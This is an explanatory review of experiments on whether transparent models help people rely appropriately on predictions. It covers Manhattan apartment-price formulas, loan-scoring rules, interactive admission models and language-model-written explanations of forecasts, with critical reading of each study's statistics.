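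The constant γ is how much accuracy that person would give up to save a second. The expected time includes one second for each item read and two for each mental calculation. In the simulations with the wine dataset, going by signs and bars was right 75.5% of the time and took 11.2 seconds, while tracing a visible tree was right 72.1% of the time and took 8.7 seconds. Someone who can use either method should therefore trace the tree if they would give up more than about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy to save a second. CoXAM learned to make such choices by trial and error, starting with four other datasets. For people who saw a mixture of trees and weights, it mostly chose to trace the tree.

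### Does CoXAM explain what people did?

For simulation, Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted CoXAM to each participant by adjusting the recall threshold, the penalty for time and the noise. For counterfactual changes, they replaced the noise with a margin for how far past the boundary the person moves an input. They then compared CoXAM's average accuracy with people's in 12 conditions, which combined the two datasets, the three kinds of explanation, and whether the explanation was visible. The correlation was 0.91 for simulation, with a typical error of 1.8 percentage points, and about 0.72 for counterfactual changes, with a typical error of 5.5 points.

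The researchers had fitted CoXAM's settings to the same trials, so these correlations don't show how well it would predict new people. Averages are also easier to match than individual answers. The reported likelihoods imply that in simulation trials, CoXAM typically gave a participant's actual answer a probability of about 58% to 62%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. In the counterfactual trials, it gave the input that a person chose to change a probability of 27% to 41%, compared with 17% for picking one of six inputs at random. In nearly every comparison, CoXAM did better than the simpler models the researchers tried. The exception was simulation with mushroom trees, where a model that follows the tree and sometimes answers at random did better after the researchers adjusted for its having fewer settings.

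CoXAM also estimates how often people used each strategy, which nobody observed in the main study. By its estimate, people with trees made about 43% of their counterfactual changes by repeating an earlier change, which succeeded only 21% to 33% of the time in the simulations. The interviews confirm that some students repeated changes, but not how often. For people with weights, CoXAM mostly chose to go by the signs and bars on the wine dataset and to multiply roughly on the mushroom dataset. The paper takes this as evidence that participants found the more successful strategy for each dataset, but CoXAM made these choices after training that rewarded it for success. Bin Rawshan and colleagues recommend using CoXAM to form hypotheses and then testing them on people.

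## Does seeing a linear model's coefficients help people use its predictions?

Most participants in the experiments so far had to work out what a model would predict. In practice, a computer usually does that, and the person only decides how much to rely on the prediction. In four experiments published in 2021, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people make better use of a linear regression's predictions when they can see its coefficients, or weights. The 3,800 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, and the researchers registered their hypotheses before each experiment, so they couldn't pick whichever comparison looked best afterwards.

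### A formula for apartment prices

Participants estimated what apartments on the Upper West Side of Manhattan had sold for. They saw eight facts about each one: bedrooms, bathrooms, square footage, total rooms, days on the market, the maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. The simpler of the two models used only two of these facts:

$$\text{price in dollars} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

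The other model kept these three numbers and added coefficients for the remaining six facts. Both models explained 82% of the variation in prices, so the six extra facts barely improved the fit. Participants saw every prediction rounded to the nearest $100,000.

In the first experiment, the researchers randomly split 1,250 people into five groups. One group saw the coefficients of the two-input model, and another saw those of the eight-input model. Two more groups saw the same models as black boxes, so they knew which facts the model used but not how it used them. The last group had no model. Everyone practised on ten apartments, learning the real price after each estimate, and then estimated the prices of twelve new ones without feedback. Each person earned $2.50 regardless of accuracy.

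For each new apartment, people with a model first guessed what it would predict. Then they saw the prediction and gave their own estimate of the selling price. If m is the model's price, u_m is the person's guess at it, and u_a is the person's own estimate, then

$$\text{simulation error} = |m-u_m|, \qquad \text{deviation} = |m-u_a|$$

One of the test apartments had one bathroom and 925 square feet. The formula gives $1,015,000, which participants saw rounded to $1.0 million. Someone who guessed that the model would predict $900,000 and then estimated $950,000 themselves would have a simulation error of $100,000 and a deviation of $50,000. The apartment sold for $925,000, so their prediction error would be $25,000.

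### Easier to simulate, but no more closely followed

The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people. The researchers divided the prices by ten to bring them close to the national median, in case people in the first experiment had reacted to Manhattan's high prices rather than to the model. The table gives the averages for the ten ordinary test apartments in both experiments.

| | Coefficients shown, 2 inputs | Coefficients shown, 8 inputs | Black box, 2 inputs | Black box, 8 inputs | No model |
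|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation error, experiment 1 | $132,000 | $261,000 | $206,000 | $239,000 | – |
| Simulation error, experiment 2 | $12,000 | $26,000 | $20,000 | $22,000 | – |
| Deviation, experiment 1 | $155,000 | $164,000 | $144,000 | $151,000 | – |
| Deviation, experiment 2 | $14,000 | $16,000 | $14,000 | $14,000 | – |
| Prediction error, experiment 1 | $233,000 | $248,000 | $232,000 | $234,000 | $331,000 |
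| Prediction error, experiment 2 | $22,000 | $26,000 | $23,000 | $23,000 | $31,000 |

People who saw the two-input formula were clearly the best at guessing what the model would predict, but in the first experiment their guesses were still off by $132,000 on average. Because of rounding, anyone who did the sum correctly could have been off by up to $50,000 but no more, so many people must have been estimating roughly or forgetting to subtract the $260,000.

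People who saw a linear model's eight coefficients made slightly worse guesses than people who saw none and had only the ten practice examples to go by. Calculating the prediction from eight coefficients takes eight multiplications.

Being able to simulate the model didn't lead people to follow it more closely. The researchers had predicted that people with the transparent two-input model would stay closer to its predictions than people with the eight-input black box. In the first experiment, they instead strayed $4,000 further, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.5). The researchers designed the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference, so a large effect is unlikely, but they could have missed a small one.

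Participants would have done better to follow the model more closely, so this was a case of underreliance. In the first experiment, people with a model were off by nearly $240,000 on average. Someone who copied the displayed prediction every time would have been off by about $165,000, based on a calculation from the published prices. It isn't surprising that people's adjustments made their estimates worse. Those with the two-input model could see six facts that it ignored, but the eight-input model used those facts and was no more accurate.

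People's reported confidence in the model was a poor guide to how they used it. In the first experiment, those with the transparent two-input model rated their confidence in its predictions a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than those with the eight-input black box, but they did not follow the predictions more closely. The difference in confidence did not reappear in the second experiment.

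### Three bathrooms in 726 square feet

The last two test apartments were traps. One had a single bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-input model prices it like this:

$$3 \times 350{,}000 + 726 \times 1{,}000 - 260{,}000 = 1{,}516{,}000$$

The eight-input model gives $1,475,960, so everyone with a model saw $1.5 million.

With one bathroom, the same apartment would cost $816,000 by this formula, so two more bathrooms nearly double the price, which is far too much. A second or third bathroom usually comes with a larger apartment, and nearly all the other two-bathroom apartments in the experiment had at least 1,140 square feet. In 726 square feet, every extra bathroom takes space from the bedroom or the kitchen, but the model still adds $350,000 for each.

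The researchers invented this apartment, so it has no selling price to check against. The other trap was a real apartment with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. It sold for $649,000, but the two-input model predicted $1.19 million, which supports the researchers' judgement.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues declined to predict the result, but they suspected that people who could see the coefficients would be better at spotting the mistake. Those people were actually worse at spotting it. The table gives the average estimates for the apartment with three bathrooms.

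| | Coefficients shown, 2 inputs | Coefficients shown, 8 inputs | Black box, 2 inputs | Black box, 8 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (model: $1.5 million) | $1.48 million | $1.38 million | $1.36 million | $1.25 million |
| Experiment 2 (model: about $150,000) | $146,000 | $136,000 | $132,000 | $122,000 |

In the first experiment, people who saw coefficients gave estimates about $125,000 higher than people with a black box, and significantly closer to the model's price (p = 0.003). Their estimates were also significantly closer in the second experiment (p < 0.001). Among people with the two-input formula, some went above the model's $1.5 million and others well below it. All four groups with a model gave higher estimates than people without one, so the black boxes also moved people's estimates towards the model's wrong price, though less strongly.

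The results for the real apartment are harder to interpret. In both experiments, people who saw coefficients made larger errors about its selling price than people with a black box (p < 0.001 and p = 0.008), but they did not deviate significantly more or less from the model's price. A difference in one measure should normally come with a difference in the other, because moving an estimate that lies between the two prices a dollar closer to the model's price adds a dollar of error. In the first experiment, the evidence for a difference in errors is so much stronger than the evidence for a difference in deviation that either many estimates fell outside that range or something is wrong with one of the tests. The paper doesn't discuss the discrepancy. The apartment with three bathrooms is therefore better evidence that coefficients affected how far people followed the model, even though nobody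 knows its true price.

People who were given any model priced the real odd apartment more accurately than the model did, but less accurately than people who worked without one. For ordinary apartments, having a model helped, and people lost accuracy when they departed from it.

### Estimating before seeing the model

Deviation is an imperfect measure of reliance because it doesn't show whether the model changed a person's estimate. Suppose the model predicts a price of $1.0 million and two people both give final estimates of $850,000, so each has a deviation of $150,000. If one started at $700,000 and moved up after seeing the model, while the other had thought $850,000 all along, the model influenced only the first.

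The third experiment, with 1,000 people, therefore used weight of advice, a measure from research on how people take advice. It needs an estimate from before the person sees the model's price, u₁, and another from afterwards, u₂:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}$$

The person who raised their estimate from $700,000 to $850,000 moved halfway to the model's prediction of $1.0 million, so their weight of advice is 150,000/300,000, or 0.5. The person who stayed at $850,000 has a weight of 0, and someone who copies the model's prediction has a weight of 1.

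Because the formula uses absolute values, it doesn't show the direction of a change. Someone who starts at $900,000 and drops to $800,000 has moved away from the model but gets a weight of 1. The weight also can't be calculated when someone's first estimate equals the model's price, and the researchers left those cases out.

Participants first estimated all twelve prices without knowing that they would later see a model. They were then shown the model and went through the same apartments again, and could revise each estimate. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose this order because of a pilot study in which people gave a first estimate, saw the model, and revised their estimate before going on to the next apartment. In the pilot, people who could see the two-input formula soon began giving first estimates close to the model's price before seeing that price. They had probably learned that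 a bathroom was worth $350,000 and a square foot $1,000, and were applying this to new apartments. This would have spoiled the measurement, but it may also be a benefit of a short formula. It fits Bin Rawshan and colleagues' finding that people who had used weights did about as well from memory as with the weights in view.

The average weight of advice was 0.64 for both models with visible coefficients, 0.55 for the two-input black box and 0.60 for the eight-input black box. The registered comparison was again between the transparent two-input model and the eight-input black box, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.2).

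However, an appendix to the earlier version of the paper compares both transparent groups with both black-box groups, and in that comparison people who saw coefficients moved significantly further towards the model (p = 0.001). In the first experiment, the same comparison showed that their predictions deviated from the model's by about $12,000 more (p = 0.02). The researchers had not registered hypotheses about these comparisons. On ordinary apartments, the coefficients may have had a small effect on reliance, but its direction changed from one experiment to the next.

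The third experiment also had a group whose black box was labeled "Human Expert" instead of "Model". Their weight of advice was 0.61, nearly the same as for the eight-input black box. Earlier research had found that people follow advice more when they think it comes from an algorithm. The researchers suspect that the label mattered less here because participants became familiar with the advice over twelve apartments.

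More importantly, people who saw coefficients were now no worse than the others at correcting the model's price for the two odd apartments (p = 0.34 and p = 0.85).

Any of several changes to the experiment could have removed the difference. Participants gave their own estimate before seeing the model's prediction, which may well protect people from a bad prediction because they have to look at the apartment first. They also practised on three apartments instead of ten, had no model during practice, and never had to guess what the model would predict.

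### Pointing out the odd apartment

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested whether those who could see the coefficients had failed to notice the strange combination of rooms. It used only the two-input model, and the researchers dropped the step in which people guessed the model's prediction. For half the participants, a red message above each odd apartment pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and a line below asked them to take this into account.

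One of the unusual apartments was the same as before. The other was even more unusual, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, and the model priced it at $1.14 million. The table shows the average estimates.

| | Coefficients shown, no message | Black box, no message | Coefficients shown, message | Black box, message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet | $1.43 million | $1.32 million | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
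| 350 square feet | $1.03 million | $0.92 million | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without the message, people who saw the coefficients gave estimates $110,000 higher for each apartment than people who didn't (p < 0.001 for both). With the message, the gap disappeared for the larger apartment and shrank to a statistically insignificant $50,000 for the smaller one (p = 0.10).

That doesn't quite establish that the message removed the gap, because a difference can be significant in one pair of groups and insignificant in another by chance. The paper doesn't report a direct test of whether the gap changed. For the larger apartment, a rough calculation from the published averages and test statistics gives a p-value of around 0.01 for the change in the gap, so the message probably did shrink it. For the smaller apartment, the change could easily be chance.

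The message also lowered the estimates of people who had a black box, so it did more than offset the effect of transparency. People read that the apartment was unusual, in what way, and that they should allow for this when estimating its price, which strongly hinted that they should lower their estimates.

A real warning system would be less reliable than the one in the experiment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases, but such a model would miss some of them and flag some ordinary ones. Every warning in the experiment was justified, so the results can't show how people would treat the message after a few false alarms.

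### Why would visible coefficients hide a mistake?

The first of the researchers' two explanations is information overload. By this they mean that a crowded screen draws attention away from some of its items, not that it strains memory. People who were busy looking at coefficients may not have noticed that an apartment had three bathrooms and one bedroom.

The other possible explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number you have just seen or thought of. In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimate with their guess at the model's prediction still on the screen. Those who saw the two-input formula guessed well, so their guess for the odd apartment was high. People with a black box guessed too low, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the strange layout, and that low guess may then have pulled their final estimate down. In the third experiment,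 everyone instead saw their own first estimate, which the model had not influenced.

Anchoring can't be the main cause, because the gap hardly shrank when the fourth experiment removed the guess. Among people with the two-input model, seeing the coefficients raised the average estimate for the 726-square-foot apartment by $120,000 in the first experiment and $110,000 in the fourth.

Overload fits the fourth experiment better, but it doesn't explain the first two well. In the first, people who saw eight coefficients corrected the price more than people who saw two, giving $1.38 million on average against $1.48 million, and the second had the same pattern. If overload were the cause, the people who saw eight should have been the most likely to miss the odd layout, because they had far more on the screen. The two black-box groups differed in the same direction, so something about the eight-input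 model seems to have made people more willing to depart from it.

The researchers do have other evidence for overload. Looking back at the first two experiments, they found that people with the transparent eight-input model simulated their model less accurately than everyone else on ordinary apartments, followed it less closely, and made larger errors in price. All three differences were statistically significant in both experiments.

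These analyses were post hoc, and the researchers ran one of them because of what they saw in the graph. The differences in price error are also small, as the researchers stress. The largest gap between any two groups with a model was about $16,000 in the first experiment, or roughly 1% of the average price, and $4,000 in the second, or about 3%. The third experiment doesn't fit the pattern, since people with the transparent eight-input model had a weight of advice as high as any other group's.

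People may also have followed this model less because they understood the display and decided that the model was wrong. Its coefficient for the total number of rooms was negative, which corrected for the overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms. To someone who doesn't know this, it looks as if an extra room makes an apartment cheaper.

Another explanation for the results with the odd apartments is that the coefficients made the model's predictions more persuasive. Someone who sees only "$1.5 million" may wonder where the number came from, but coefficients such as $350,000 per bathroom show how the model calculated it, and the arithmetic is correct. The researchers had raised this possibility before the first experiment. The fourth experiment can't show whether people had accepted the model's arithmetic or overlooked the strange layout, because a message telling them to allow for the layout would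 help in either case. Recording where people looked, or asking them to think aloud, might separate the two explanations, but the researchers did neither and list this as a limitation.

The coefficients did help the researchers themselves find the mistake. They saw from the formula that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they designed the odd apartments around that. They point out that this would have been harder with a black box. But they were searching for a weakness and knew how regressions go wrong, while the participants had to price one apartment after another and hadn't been asked to check the formula.

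### How much rests on three apartments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one kind of model, in one domain, on laypeople in short sessions. Doctors, judges, data scientists or people who use a model at work every day might respond differently. Participants' pay also didn't depend on their accuracy, so they had little reason to study the coefficients.

A more serious limit is the small number of mistakes tested. The evidence on whether people catch errors comes from three apartments, two of them invented. All three had too many bathrooms, and the model's price was too high for each. Each experiment had hundreds of participants, so chance differences between people are unlikely to explain the result. But the p-values don't measure whether it would hold for other mistakes.

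Seeing the coefficients should help people catch some mistakes. If the formula had subtracted $350,000 per bathroom, anyone who saw it could have spotted the problem at once, while people with a black box would have had to infer it from the predictions. The problem with the actual bathroom coefficient is harder to spot because the coefficient is reasonable for most apartments and misleads only in an unusual case. To catch it, a person has to notice what is unusual about the apartment and connect that with the formula.

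The comparison between two and eight inputs is also complicated by the fact that people with the two-input model could see six facts it ignored, which may have made them think less of it. The researchers suggest that people might have viewed the model differently if they had known that those facts wouldn't improve its accuracy.

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) argues that the results can't be generalised, because working out a linear model's prediction takes only simple multiplication, while current models are far more complex. This is a fair objection to using the simulation results as evidence about large neural networks, but it matters much less for small models that a person could be shown. If anything, the simplicity makes the main finding more striking, since people who saw a formula they could work through in their heads corrected its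 worst mistake less than people who weren't shown the formula.

### What have later experiments added?

No other team appears to have repeated the four experiments exactly, although Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues have put their data and code online. The closest thing to an outside test is an experiment in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020). It showed 796 people on Mechanical Turk pairs of models that predicted the price of Airbnb listings, and asked which model would be more accurate in the real world. One model in each pair was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. Both were used to predict prices in New York, so the New York model was the right choice.

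Participants saw a bar chart of each model's most important inputs. Depending on the group, the bars came from a linear model (ridge or lasso regression), from SHAP (a post-hoc method that divides a black box's prediction among its inputs), or from random numbers, which served as a placebo. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Source of the bars | 19 numerical inputs | With 8 further inputs, mostly categories |
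|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

Ridge regression did best on the first set of inputs and worst on the second, so the benefit of a linear model depended on the data. Varying the number of bars from 1 to 19 had no detectable effect. Dinu and colleagues contrast this with the finding that people simulate a model better when it has fewer inputs, and question whether people's ability to simulate a model is a good measure of its interpretability.

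The two results are compatible, because choosing the better of two models is a different task from predicting one model's output. People shown the placebo also did suspiciously well on the second set of inputs. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people without useful information chose the model with the smaller error on the example in front of them, which happened to be right in six cases out of ten. The experiment is therefore a reason not to generalise from simulation to other tasks, but it doesn't cast doubt on the apartment results, as Dinu and colleagues also say.

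In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022), Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues asked 664 people to predict house prices in an American town with the help of a model that lacked some of the facts they could see. Some participants learned about this during training. Others also got reminders during the task of which facts the model lacked.

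The reminders made people more likely to combine the model's prediction with their own judgement, but they didn't make the estimates more accurate. Among people with less experience of looking at houses, those who heard about the missing facts only in training did worse, and the reminders reduced this harm. A general warning that a model leaves things out therefore seems less useful than a message about the particular fact that matters. But the two experiments used different houses and models, and nobody has compared the two kinds of warning directly.

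In every group, Holstein and colleagues' participants were more accurate than the model alone, whereas people pricing ordinary Manhattan apartments were less accurate than their model. One likely reason is that the facts missing from Holstein and colleagues' model were among the eight that best predicted a house's price, so people had useful information to add. With the Manhattan apartments, the facts that the two-input model ignored barely helped predict the price.

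Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also recommend asking people for their own estimate before they see the model. In *(De)Noise*, Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024) used the same Manhattan data and had 643 participants price apartments alone, then review their estimates. People who saw a model's predictions during the review ended up more accurate, and agreed more with one another, than people who reviewed their estimates without them. Evidently, people can still learn from a model after committing to a number. But no group saw the predictions from the start, and the experiment didn't vary whether people saw coefficients, so it can't confirm that estimating first protects against a model's mistakes.

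It did include a gentler way of drawing attention to a doubtful estimate. Some participants reviewed their estimates for pairs of apartments, which an algorithm chose because the participant had ranked the two differently from most people. This also made their estimates more accurate, but less so than seeing the model's predictions did. Telling participants that most people disagreed with their ranking made no significant difference. If the same holds for odd apartments, a display could show the one with three bathrooms next to an ordinary one of the same size and let people notice the problem themselves.

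## Does the form in which a model is written change how much people rely on it?

Skirzynski and colleagues' *What do we even know about interpretability?* showed every participant the whole model, unlike the apartment experiments, in which only some people saw the formula. Some participants used a DNF rule and others used a logically equivalent score function. People with the score function relied on the model more and made more costly errors. When the researchers gave the score function non-integer coefficients, people behaved much like those with the DNF rule.

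The lender's two-of-three rule can illustrate all three versions. The decimals below are invented for this example.

| Form | Approve if | An applicant who meets B and C |
|---|---|---|
| DNF | (A and B) or (A and C) or (B and C) | The last pair matches |
| Score, whole numbers | A + B + C ≥ 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Score, decimals | 2.37A + 1.84B + 2.09C ≥ 3.5 | 1.84 + 2.09 = 3.93 |

No single condition reaches 3.5 and every pair exceeds it, so the three versions approve the same people and differ only in the effort needed to read them.

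The abstract describes the differences in reliance and decision quality as significant, but gives no task, sample size, payoffs or effect sizes. The gap could be two percentage points or thirty. "More costly errors" could mean that people made costly errors more often, or that their errors were costlier on average. If the groups were small, the decimal group could have resembled the DNF group by chance.

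Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun (2024), in *On Interpretability and Overreliance*, compared transparent models with a black box. They controlled for participants' prior beliefs and measured reliance against what a rational person would have done with the same information. They found that transparent models could lead to overreliance, and that the amount differed between models they considered equally interpretable.

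This abstract also omits the numbers. Neither abstract makes clear whether the two workshop papers used different participants, so treating them as independent evidence is less safe than not doing so. Skirzynski and colleagues conclude that transparency is currently counterproductive for promoting appropriate reliance. That conclusion is strong for a finding that transparent models *can* lead to overreliance, but it fits the results for the odd apartments in three of the four earlier experiments.

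### When is following the model justified?

Suppose a lender earns $100 if the borrower repays a loan, loses $400 if the borrower defaults, and gains nothing by refusing the loan. Approving makes sense only if the chance of repayment is above 80%, because at 80% the expected gain and the expected loss are both $80.

A loan officer reads an application and puts the chance of repayment at 60%. The model then recommends approval. The officer knows that the model approves 90% of the applicants who would repay and 30% of those who would default. By Bayes' rule, the new chance of repayment is

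$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.54}{0.66} \approx 0.82$$

The expected profit from approving is now about $9, so the officer should follow the model. If the borrower defaults, the officer has lost $400 but has not overrelied on the model.

A second officer knows that the applicant's employer is in trouble, and starts with a 50% estimate that the applicant will repay. The same recommendation raises this estimate to only 75%, at which approving has an expected loss of $25. If the second officer approves because the model recommended it, that is overreliance, even if the borrower repays in full.

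Since the two officers should respond differently to the same advice, an experimenter who doesn't know their prior beliefs can't tell who relied too much. Experimenters can ask participants about these beliefs. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants stated before and after each trial how accurate they thought an AI was. Prior beliefs can also affect how people read an explanation. The field experiment in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) found that people used their existing beliefs to interpret explanations based on a model's inputs, which led to confirmation bias.

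The officers also needed to know the payoffs and the model's error rates. The blog post *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* (2024) argues that researchers can call decisions flawed only if they state what the best decision would have been and give participants enough information to work it out. An officer who wasn't told the 90% and 30% figures may have followed the model too often because of a reasonable but wrong guess about its accuracy.

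If the officer's 60% already reflects the income and repayment record that the model uses, the model's answer adds less than the calculation suggests. The calculation is correct only if the two error rates hold among applicants whom the officer would rate at 60%, not just among applicants in general. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people update their beliefs after AI recommendations, computes one Bayesian benchmark that allows for this dependence and another that ignores it.

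A rational person would treat two equivalent forms of a model the same way, because both carry the same information. If the people given the DNF rule and those given the score function had the same prior beliefs on average but relied on the model to different degrees, at least one group must not have acted rationally, though the difference alone doesn't show which. If the group that relied less was ignoring a good model, the group that relied more was closer to rational behavior.

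Comparing reliance on a formula with reliance on a black box is less straightforward. Guo and colleagues point out that a perfectly informed decision-maker learns nothing new from an explanation, because that person already knows how the model's answers relate to the truth. Real participants don't know this, so those who see that a formula ignores the employer's troubles learn something about when it will fail. The right amount of reliance may therefore differ between people who see the formula and people who don't.

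### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

Guo and colleagues also calculate how much people lose by following the model too often or too rarely, and how much by following it in the wrong cases.

In this example, the officer and the model disagree on 100 applications, and each correct decision earns one point. Sixty of the applications look ordinary, and the model is right on 54 of them. The other 40 contain a note about trouble at the applicant's employer, and the model is right on only 16 of them. The officer follows the model on 50 of the ordinary applications and 30 of those with a note. Within each group, the officer is equally likely to follow the model whether it is right or wrong.

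| Policy | Ordinary files: model followed | Files with a note: model followed | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the model | 60 | 40 | 70 |
| Best policy | 60 | 0 | 78 |
| Best policy that follows the model 80 times | 60 | 20 | 74 |
| The officer | 50 | 30 | 64 |

The officer earns 14 points less than the best policy. The officer loses 4 of these points by following the model 80 times instead of 60, and Guo and colleagues call this reliance loss. The other 10 are lost by following the model on the wrong files, which they call discrimination loss. To compare experiments, they divide each loss by the most that combining the two judgements could have added, which here is 78 − 70 = 8 points.

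Guo and colleagues applied this method to three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and co-workers, people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI's help. They followed the AI more often than they should have, but this hurt their performance very little compared with accepting its advice on the wrong questions. In another, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and the AI was so much better than they were that even a perfect combination of the two would barely have beaten the AI alone. Even so, people came closer to the AI's accuracy when they were told how accurate it was than when they saw a heatmap explaining its answer, mainly because they were better at choosing when to follow it.

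Those experiments did not compare forms of a transparent model, but the same distinction matters for the score function. A general warning might help its readers if they mostly followed the model too often, but if they followed it on the wrong cases, they would need help recognising those cases. The abstracts report overreliance and serious errors, but not how much of the loss came from each problem.

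### Why would easy arithmetic make people rely on a model?

One plausible explanation is that people mistake checking the arithmetic for checking the decision. Anyone can add up a few whole-number points and get the model's answer, which may be reassuring. But the sum can be correct even when the model omits something important, such as the fact that the applicant's employer is about to close. With decimals, some people presumably give up on the arithmetic and go back to their own judgement.

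There is also a reason to expect the opposite. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* proposes that people choose strategically whether to engage with an explanation, and finds situations in which explanations reduce overreliance. If people engage more when it takes less effort, they should scrutinize an easy score more than a difficult one. Both ideas can be true, because scrutiny helps only when it can expose a wrong answer. Adding up the lender's points confirms the model's calculation but gives no evidence about whether this borrower will repay.

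People may also react to what each form makes visible. The DNF rule states that B and C are enough for approval, so readers can see that the lender accepts people with insufficient income, and they may object. The score function approves the same people, but readers have to work that out. This doesn't easily explain the result for decimals, because the policy is at least as hard to see with decimals as with whole numbers. The two groups would have to have behaved alike by coincidence, one because it objected to the rule and the other because it was put off by the arithmetic.

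A score also produces a total, and three points look safer than two. Readers may treat the total as a measure of confidence even if nobody has told them it is one. Xuan, Small and colleagues describe a similar problem in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, in which people read too much into what an intelligible explanation leaves unspecified. Decimal weights also give totals, but fewer people would bother to calculate them.

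The experiments themselves may encourage overreliance. Zhang, Tong and colleagues note in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* that participants typically make a long series of decisions, which may make them more complacent than they would be in many real situations. Complacency could raise reliance in every group, but it would explain a difference in reliance between two forms of a model only if people became complacent sooner with one of them.

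Showing people the finished total for both kinds of score would help to separate these explanations, because nobody would have to add anything up. Any remaining difference between whole numbers and decimals would then have to come from how the numbers look or what people take them to mean.

The question matters for algorithms designed to produce whole-number scores, such as Ustun and Rudin's method, which searches for an accurate risk score with few inputs and small integer coefficients. If the result for score functions holds up, the small integers that let a physician add up a score at the bedside may also make the physician too willing to follow it. Using decimals to discourage people would be a poor remedy, because it could also put them off good recommendations. The people who priced ordinary apartments, for example, would have done better to follow their model more closely.

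### Letting people experiment with a model

A designer can also leave the formula alone and let people try different inputs. Cheng, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (2019), using a linear model for admission to a master's degree. The model used fifteen facts about an applicant to give one of four answers, from strong reject to strong accept. To train it, the researchers generated 100 student profiles from a university's aggregate statistics, and two of the researchers labelled them.

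The researchers recruited people on Mechanical Turk in August 2018 and analysed 199 responses. About 70% of participants said they knew little or nothing about algorithms. The researchers randomly assigned them to five groups. Two groups saw a bar made up of each fact's weighted contribution, with the boundaries between the model's four possible answers marked on it. One of these groups could change an applicant's details and watch the answer update, while the other could only browse fixed profiles. Two more groups used the interactive and static versions without the bar, so the model was a black box to them. The control group saw only a list of the facts the model considered.

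Everyone then took a twelve-question quiz and could earn up to $3 for correct answers. They predicted the model's decisions, judged which change would help an applicant most, and said what would happen if an "unnamed attribute" increased. The researchers hid the names of these attributes because most people would guess that a higher grade average helps, even if they had learned nothing about the model.

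The table gives the group averages implied by the paper's regression results.

| Display | Quiz score out of 12 | Minutes | Self-rated understanding (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workings shown, interactive | 7.5 | 11.9 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| Black box, interactive | 6.9 | 10.0 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Workings shown, static | 6.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Black box, static | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| List of facts only | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.5 |

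People who could experiment with a black box scored about one question higher, and took longer, than people who saw the workings but couldn't change anything. On average, being able to experiment added about 1.6 correct answers and four minutes, while seeing the workings added about 0.7 correct answers.

Cheng and colleagues report larger effects of about two questions for interaction and one for showing the workings. But those figures match the group averages only if the comparison group combines the control group with the people who had a static black box, which lowers the baseline. The text also describes all four displays as significantly better than the list of facts, although the paper's table shows no significant improvement for the static black box. Interaction has a clear benefit either way, while the benefit of showing the workings is smaller and less certain.

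It is also unclear how much of the higher score reflects understanding. The paper describes the time as spent using the displays to answer the quiz, which suggests that people still had them open. Someone with an interactive display could then enter the applicant from a question and read off the model's answer. This would be a good way to answer an applicant's question, but it doesn't show that the person could predict the model's answer without the display.

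People with the interactive displays rated their own understanding higher than people who had seen only the list, but their trust was no different. Some wrote that they disliked the idea of a machine making the final decision, or that a computer would miss exceptional cases. The unnamed attributes put others off, but every group saw them, so they can't explain why trust didn't differ between groups.

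This is some evidence that people don't always trust a model more when they feel they understand it. It doesn't contradict the score function result, because Cheng and colleagues measured trust with a questionnaire and didn't ask participants to decide whether to accept a recommendation. People may follow a model's advice without reporting more trust in it.

### Putting the output into prose

Language models can turn a table of numbers into a readable paragraph. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested such paragraphs on forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. The forecasts came from XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, and the paragraphs described SHAP values, so they were post-hoc explanations of a black box. GPT-4o (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (early 2025) wrote the explanations and then judged the forecasts in place of people.

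In the first task, the judges estimated which of four ranges each forecast's error fell into. They were right 41.7% of the time with the SHAP values and accuracy figures, and 39.2% when they also had the prose, a difference that was not statistically significant. Prose didn't improve accuracy in any of the five tasks. When the inputs were unlike the training data, the prose made the judges worse at flagging unreliable forecasts.

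Lukassen and colleagues also report that the explanations raised the judges' confidence, and that the presence of text mattered more than its content. But in the first task, adding prose to the numbers raised confidence only from 3.81 to 3.92 on a five-point scale, which could easily be chance. It is unclear whether people would react as these judges did, or whether the result extends to small models. A paragraph about SHAP values leaves out most of how XGBoost reached its forecast, whereas "approve anyone who meets at least two of the three conditions" is the lender's entire rule.

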